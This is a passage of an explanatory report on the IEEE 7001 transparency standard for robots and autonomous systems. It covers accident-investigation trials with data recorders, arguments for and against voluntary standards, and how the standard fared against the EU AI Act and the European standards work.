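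The investigators had low confidence in their account of the scuffle. The log recorded no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but without the muscle signals they could not be sure. They had high confidence about the second accident because every reading dropped to zero when Paul fell. Winfield and colleagues call this "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. Yet they recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to the recorder, because a row of zeros could equally mean the recorder had failed. Testimony supported the power loss explanation, since Paul said the device had stopped responding and the paramedic could not move the arm.

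The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot trends or replay the events. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. However, they warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive but incomplete.

The recorders compare as follows against the levels for investigators in the June 2020 draft. Pepper and the robot dog cannot be graded because the project's announcements do not list what they recorded.

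| Recorder | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft black box standard, compulsory fields only | 0 | Needs no record of the scene or the robot's actions |
| Draft black box standard, all fields in use | 4, or 2 if an assessor does not accept a draft as a standard | Can store images, sound, commands, movements, decisions and reasons, but includes no visualisation tools |
| Rose's fictional care robot | 2 | Logs actions, inputs and outputs, but follows no standard |
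| Exoskeleton | 0 | Meets most of level 2 but does not record the scene, which level 1 requires |

The exoskeleton's grade shows a weakness in the scale. The robot's log helped to explain the more serious accident, but the levels are cumulative, so it gets a grade of 0 because it has no camera or other scene recorder. The visualisation tool the investigators wanted belongs to level 5, so a maker who supplied one with a simple log would get no credit for the tool. The scale might serve investigators better if it graded the tools separately from the contents of the log.

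These exercises offer encouraging evidence for recorders, but they are not strong tests. The team planned the robot's failure each time, and no second group of investigators tried to solve the same case without the log. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation of the exoskeleton accident, had also helped write the project's framework for investigations.

### Use by other researchers

Few people outside the working group seem to have published grades for real robots. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the five groups, the STA and the STS in a review of standards, but does not grade a system. It also outlines its own, broader assessment process, in which transparency falls under a category called "regulatability".

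A real hospital robot is a closer match to the nextVac example. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (2023), McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the risk assessment method of BS 8611 with an "ethics canvas", which they describe as a way to align robots with ethics and with the places where people use them. Their summary of the method does not mention the transparency levels, and Winfield was a co-author, so the paper is evidence for the use of BS 8611 rather than for independent use of IEEE 7001. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* cites IEEE 7001, so researchers were still referring to the standard in July 2026, but the citation does not show that they assessed a robot against it.

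The closest thing to an outside trial is the interview study by Schor and colleagues, in which designers judged the user levels against invented scenarios. An STA can be an internal document, so companies may be grading their products privately, and the lack of published grades is only weak evidence that nobody uses the levels. But without published grades, buyers and researchers have no real profiles to compare.

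## What a voluntary standard can achieve: Winfield's case and the objections

Nobody has to follow IEEE 7001, so its effect depends on who chooses to use it and why. Winfield's case for voluntary standards starts from the claim, in his 2019 article, that every standard embodies a principle, often an ethical one. The safety standard for personal care robots embodies the principle that products should do no harm, and Wi-Fi embodies the benefits of devices that work together. He calls these implicit ethical standards. An explicit one addresses a stated ethical concern and is meant to remove the harm, reduce it, or "at the very least highlight" it. IEEE 7001 mostly does the last of these, because a low grade shows people that a robot is opaque without making it less so.

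He also thought that people working on AI ethics had written plenty of principles but done too little to put them into practice. An informal survey in December 2017 found ten sets of principles for robotics and AI, seven of them published that year. A developer needs more than the principle that AI should be transparent to know what to build, and a standard can specify requirements that another person can check.

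The last part of Winfield's case is that ethics underpins standards, some of which later become law. When a peer asked in October 2017 whether ethical AI required regulation, he told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that "we need standards more than we need regulation". But he added that some standards would need "teeth", and that regulation should make them compulsory for safety-critical systems. A voluntary standard is therefore useful before anyone enforces it, because regulators who decide to act have a technical text to start from.

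### Four routes to adoption

Winfield describes four ways in which a voluntary standard can spread.

A formally voluntary standard becomes mandatory in practice if a licensing authority refuses to let systems operate unless they comply with it. Winfield named P7001 as a candidate for this kind of requirement, along with P7009, which covers fail-safe design.

Companies can also comply to gain an advantage over competitors, especially with customers who care about ethics. Engineers who belong to bodies such as IEEE accept a duty under professional codes to behave ethically, and may then press their employers to adopt ethical standards. Finally, a government can require compliance in its contracts, which affects its suppliers and their own suppliers without any new law. Winfield's examples of this last route were the standards on data, privacy, bias and facial analysis, not P7001.

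The market route is the easiest to check for IEEE 7001, because a maker gains no advantage from a grade it keeps private. Very few grades are public, so this route has probably not worked so far. Professional pressure is harder to observe, but it is discouraging that most of the designers Schor and colleagues interviewed did not use standards for this kind of work.

Procurement looks more promising. In March 2025 IEEE approved a separate standard for buying AI systems, IEEE 3119. A hospital buying a cleaning robot could write a minimum transparency level for each of IEEE 7001's five groups into its tender. If the draft's rule still applies, a user manual is enough for compliance, so the hospital would have to state the levels it wants.

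### The comparison with Wi-Fi

Konstantinos Karachalios, who gave evidence with Winfield to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, cited Wi-Fi as proof that voluntary standards can be powerful. Nobody has to use it, he said, but "everybody uses it because it is useful". He hoped engineers would adopt the ethical standards for the same reason.

Wi-Fi is a poor guide to whether companies will adopt a transparency standard. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law review article in favour of private standards, Mueller and Yoo (2025) distinguish standards that make products work together, which companies have strong incentives to adopt, from standards that mainly add costs. Their example of the second kind is a standard against algorithmic bias, which may not help a company's profits, at least in the short term.

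Much of IEEE 7001 belongs with the bias standard. A laptop maker that left out Wi-Fi would quickly lose customers because they couldn't get online wirelessly, but a robot maker can leave out a data recorder, save money and sell a robot that works just as well. The recorder benefits investigators, courts and future accident victims, none of whom are buying the robot. The maker may even see the log as a risk, since a lawyer could use it against the company.

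Competition also works differently for a transparency standard, because users are unlikely to notice that a robot keeps poor records until something goes wrong. Mueller and Yoo recall that many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Users could notice both advantages every day.

Manufacturers have more incentive to be transparent to some stakeholder groups than to others. Clear instructions and the ability to answer questions may help sell a robot. Engineers can use its explanations to find faults during testing, so some of the work pays for itself. The incentive is weakest for bystanders and accident investigators, so a purely voluntary standard is most likely to fail them.

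### Winfield's view of regulation in 2025

In 2017 Winfield had put standards ahead of regulation. In February 2025 he attended the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, in Paris. He wrote afterwards in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (Winfield, 2025) that he was "*very* pleased" by the strong consensus on the need for regulation, supported by standards.

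His emphasis has changed, but his position has changed less than the two remarks suggest. He has not said that voluntary standards failed, and in 2017 he already wanted compulsory standards for safety-critical systems and a law giving accident investigators access to the data from driverless cars. When the Lords asked each witness for one recommendation, he proposed an AI watchdog to advise government.

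The conference's call to action also included mandatory reporting of incidents, which Winfield had lobbied for. In a June 2025 talk, he said the public AI incidents database almost certainly showed only "the tip of the iceberg", because it relies on cases that reached the press. A reporting duty would also make recorders more useful, because a log explains an accident only if somebody knows to investigate. Although IEEE 7001 can specify the log, it cannot oblige a company to report the accident.

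### Capture and enforcement

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, wrote an article with Winfield in 2017 on standards for ethical design. By January 2023 she had become more doubtful, and in *More Skeptical About Standards* (Bryson, 2023) she expressed concern that standards "are too much used for regulatory capture and interference". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

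Mueller and Yoo defend private standards but describe how capture can happen. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists who can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own, while a charity may struggle to send one person to the meetings. A dominant company can push for requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Because the subject is technical, other members may not notice whom a design choice favours. A transparency standard also involves a political judgement, since someone has to decide how far the public's interest in information outweighs the burden that disclosure places on the developer.

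Enforcement is a separate problem. Critics have accused companies of "ethics washing", or using vague principles to reassure the public without changing anything. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that sceptics expect the same from voluntary standards. IEEE 7001 is much more specific than a list of principles, but a company can still grade its own product and withhold a bad result.

The capture objection does not fit the levels in IEEE 7001 well, because a group that wanted to protect manufacturers would hardly have set requirements that most products could not meet. The objection is stronger against the draft's compliance rule, which lets nearly every manufacturer claim success. Companies benefit from that rule, though this isn't evidence that they pushed for it.

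Mueller and Yoo reply that no way of governing AI is ideal, so critics should compare private standards with regulation as it exists. Regulators struggle to hire experts when new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 in the private sector. Governments have also chosen bad technical standards. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement, and abandoned it within a few years, partly because a researcher had found serious flaws. Public rule-making doesn't prevent capture either. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They conclude that private standards are the best of the "second-best" options.

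They also give reasons why companies might follow standards that bring no direct reward:

- Companies may adopt strict standards to head off stricter laws.
- The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard.
- A company that someone sues for negligence can point to a recognised standard as evidence, though not proof, that it took reasonable care.

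The Wi-Fi comparison leaves out a motive that negligence law gives robot makers. A maker might fit a recorder because it expects to have to defend itself one day. The point about false claims is weaker, because compliance requires so little.

All three reasons depend on binding law. The threat of regulation gives companies a reason to act only if they believe a government will carry it out. So Mueller and Yoo make a good case for letting private bodies write the technical details, but a weaker one for relying on private standards alone. Winfield's position in 2017 was already close to the first view.

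### The EU's AI Act as a test

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act sets requirements, including record keeping, transparency and human oversight, for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It states what developers must achieve and leaves the details of how to achieve it to technical standards. This should have been a good opportunity for IEEE 7001, which already covered some of these requirements.

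The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, compared IEEE documents with the Act's requirements while the Act was still a proposal. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed eight documents, including the October 2021 draft of P7001. Two experts assessed each document separately and then agreed on scores from 0 to 1. Each score is roughly how much of a legal requirement the document covers, multiplied by how deeply it covers it.

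| Requirement in the proposed Act | Score for P7001 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | 0.75 | Practical detail on time stamps, standard formats, inputs, outputs and decisions |
| Human oversight | 0.38 | Helps people to understand and monitor a system, but says less about how they can control it |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.22 | Concentrates on explaining behaviour and covers only part of what the instructions for use must contain |

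IEEE 7001, a transparency standard, scored lowest on transparency because the word means something different in the Act. The Act requires that organisations using a system receive information about its purpose, performance, limitations and risks. IEEE 7001 is mainly about why a system behaved as it did, which matters more for record keeping and oversight.

Soler Garrido and colleagues had two main criticisms of P7001. They found words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" too imprecise for assessors to apply consistently. They also said the highest levels required explanations that might be difficult to achieve in practice, while the Commission wanted established and robust methods. Mueller and Yoo similarly suggest that explainability standards may have to wait for the technology to mature. Even so, Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that European standards writers draw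 on P7001, especially for logging.

They could only recommend borrowing, because following an IEEE standard does not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product meets the matching requirements of the Act. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a standard gains this status when the European Commission requests it, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission assesses it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission named the recognised organisations as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which do not include IEEE. A maker that reached the top level for all five groups would still have to show separately that its product met the Act.

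CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones under long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. Soler Garrido and colleagues reported that ISO and IEC were already adopting IEEE 7000, a related standard on ethical design, which would make European adoption easier. For P7001, Soler Garrido and colleagues suggested reusing some of the content.

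### Where the European standards stand

The European work is late. In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One of these, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), is a small group of experts who will finish the six most delayed drafts. The committee had planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but it has since split them into three.

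The logging part opened for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists it as not harmonised, so it creates no presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC is also drafting a transparency part. For the human oversight part, the German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives a public comment deadline of 7 October 2026. That left less than three months to deal with the comments and publish on time.

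The logging draft is the best place to look for the influence of IEEE 7001, because the Joint Research Centre saw the closest match there. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) requires developers to identify which events to log, including events that help people analyse hazardous situations, detect substantial changes to a system and monitor it after sale. It also links its general requirements to "levels of traceability", which resembles the graded approach of IEEE 7001. But IEEE 7001 is not among the three other documents that the draft makes part of its requirements. Those are two European drafts, on quality management and risk management, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging that was also unfinished.

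ISO and IEC normally supply the technical specification, and the European standard connects it to the law, as Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*. Transparency has followed the same pattern. In 2025 the European bodies adopted ISO/IEC's classification of transparency information (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The content of IEEE 7001 was relevant to the logging draft, but ISO and IEC had the formal agreements, and IEEE 7001 has no binding role in the draft. Ideas can still pass from one standard to another without a formal reference, since the same experts often sit on several committees. IEEE 7001 also had two qualities that the Commission's scientists wanted. It grades products, and it sets requirements where many other documents only give advice. The Joint Research Centre had complained that existing international standards tend to protect the organisation using AI, when the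 Act needs standards that look at the product and its risks to people.

The European process also gives Bryson's objection some support. The Commission said the committee's minutes could not be released to the general public because of data protection and copyright, and the European Ombudsman questioned it about this. Without the minutes, outsiders cannot easily check which companies argued for which requirements, including those on transparency. ETUC reports that measures to speed up the work worried some of the committee's own experts. None of this proves capture, and Bryson herself expected that "probably something good will come out" of the European effort.

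The AI Act supports part of Winfield's theory. Voluntary standards can gain legal weight, and ethical concerns reach the law partly through them. But he described standards coming first and regulation later making some of them compulsory. In the EU, the law was proposed first, in April 2021. In May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, the Commission asked its recognised standards bodies to write standards to fit it. IEEE 7001 was ready early, but that was not enough to give it a place among those standards.

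### Successors for particular fields

IEEE intended the standard as a base for more specific ones, so a fair measure of its success would be whether those are written, as well as whether IEEE 7001 itself is used in practice. Manufacturers would probably find the specific standards easier to apply, because one for surgical robots could specify exactly what a surgeon needs to know, while IEEE 7001 can only require information that suits the user.

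It is unclear whether IEEE has started such a standard, which might be numbered something like 7001.1. In November 2025 ETUC listed other bodies' international projects on AI standards for finance and healthcare, including a healthcare edition of ISO and IEC's AI vocabulary. If those projects set transparency requirements, manufacturers in these fields may have little reason to wait for a version of IEEE 7001.
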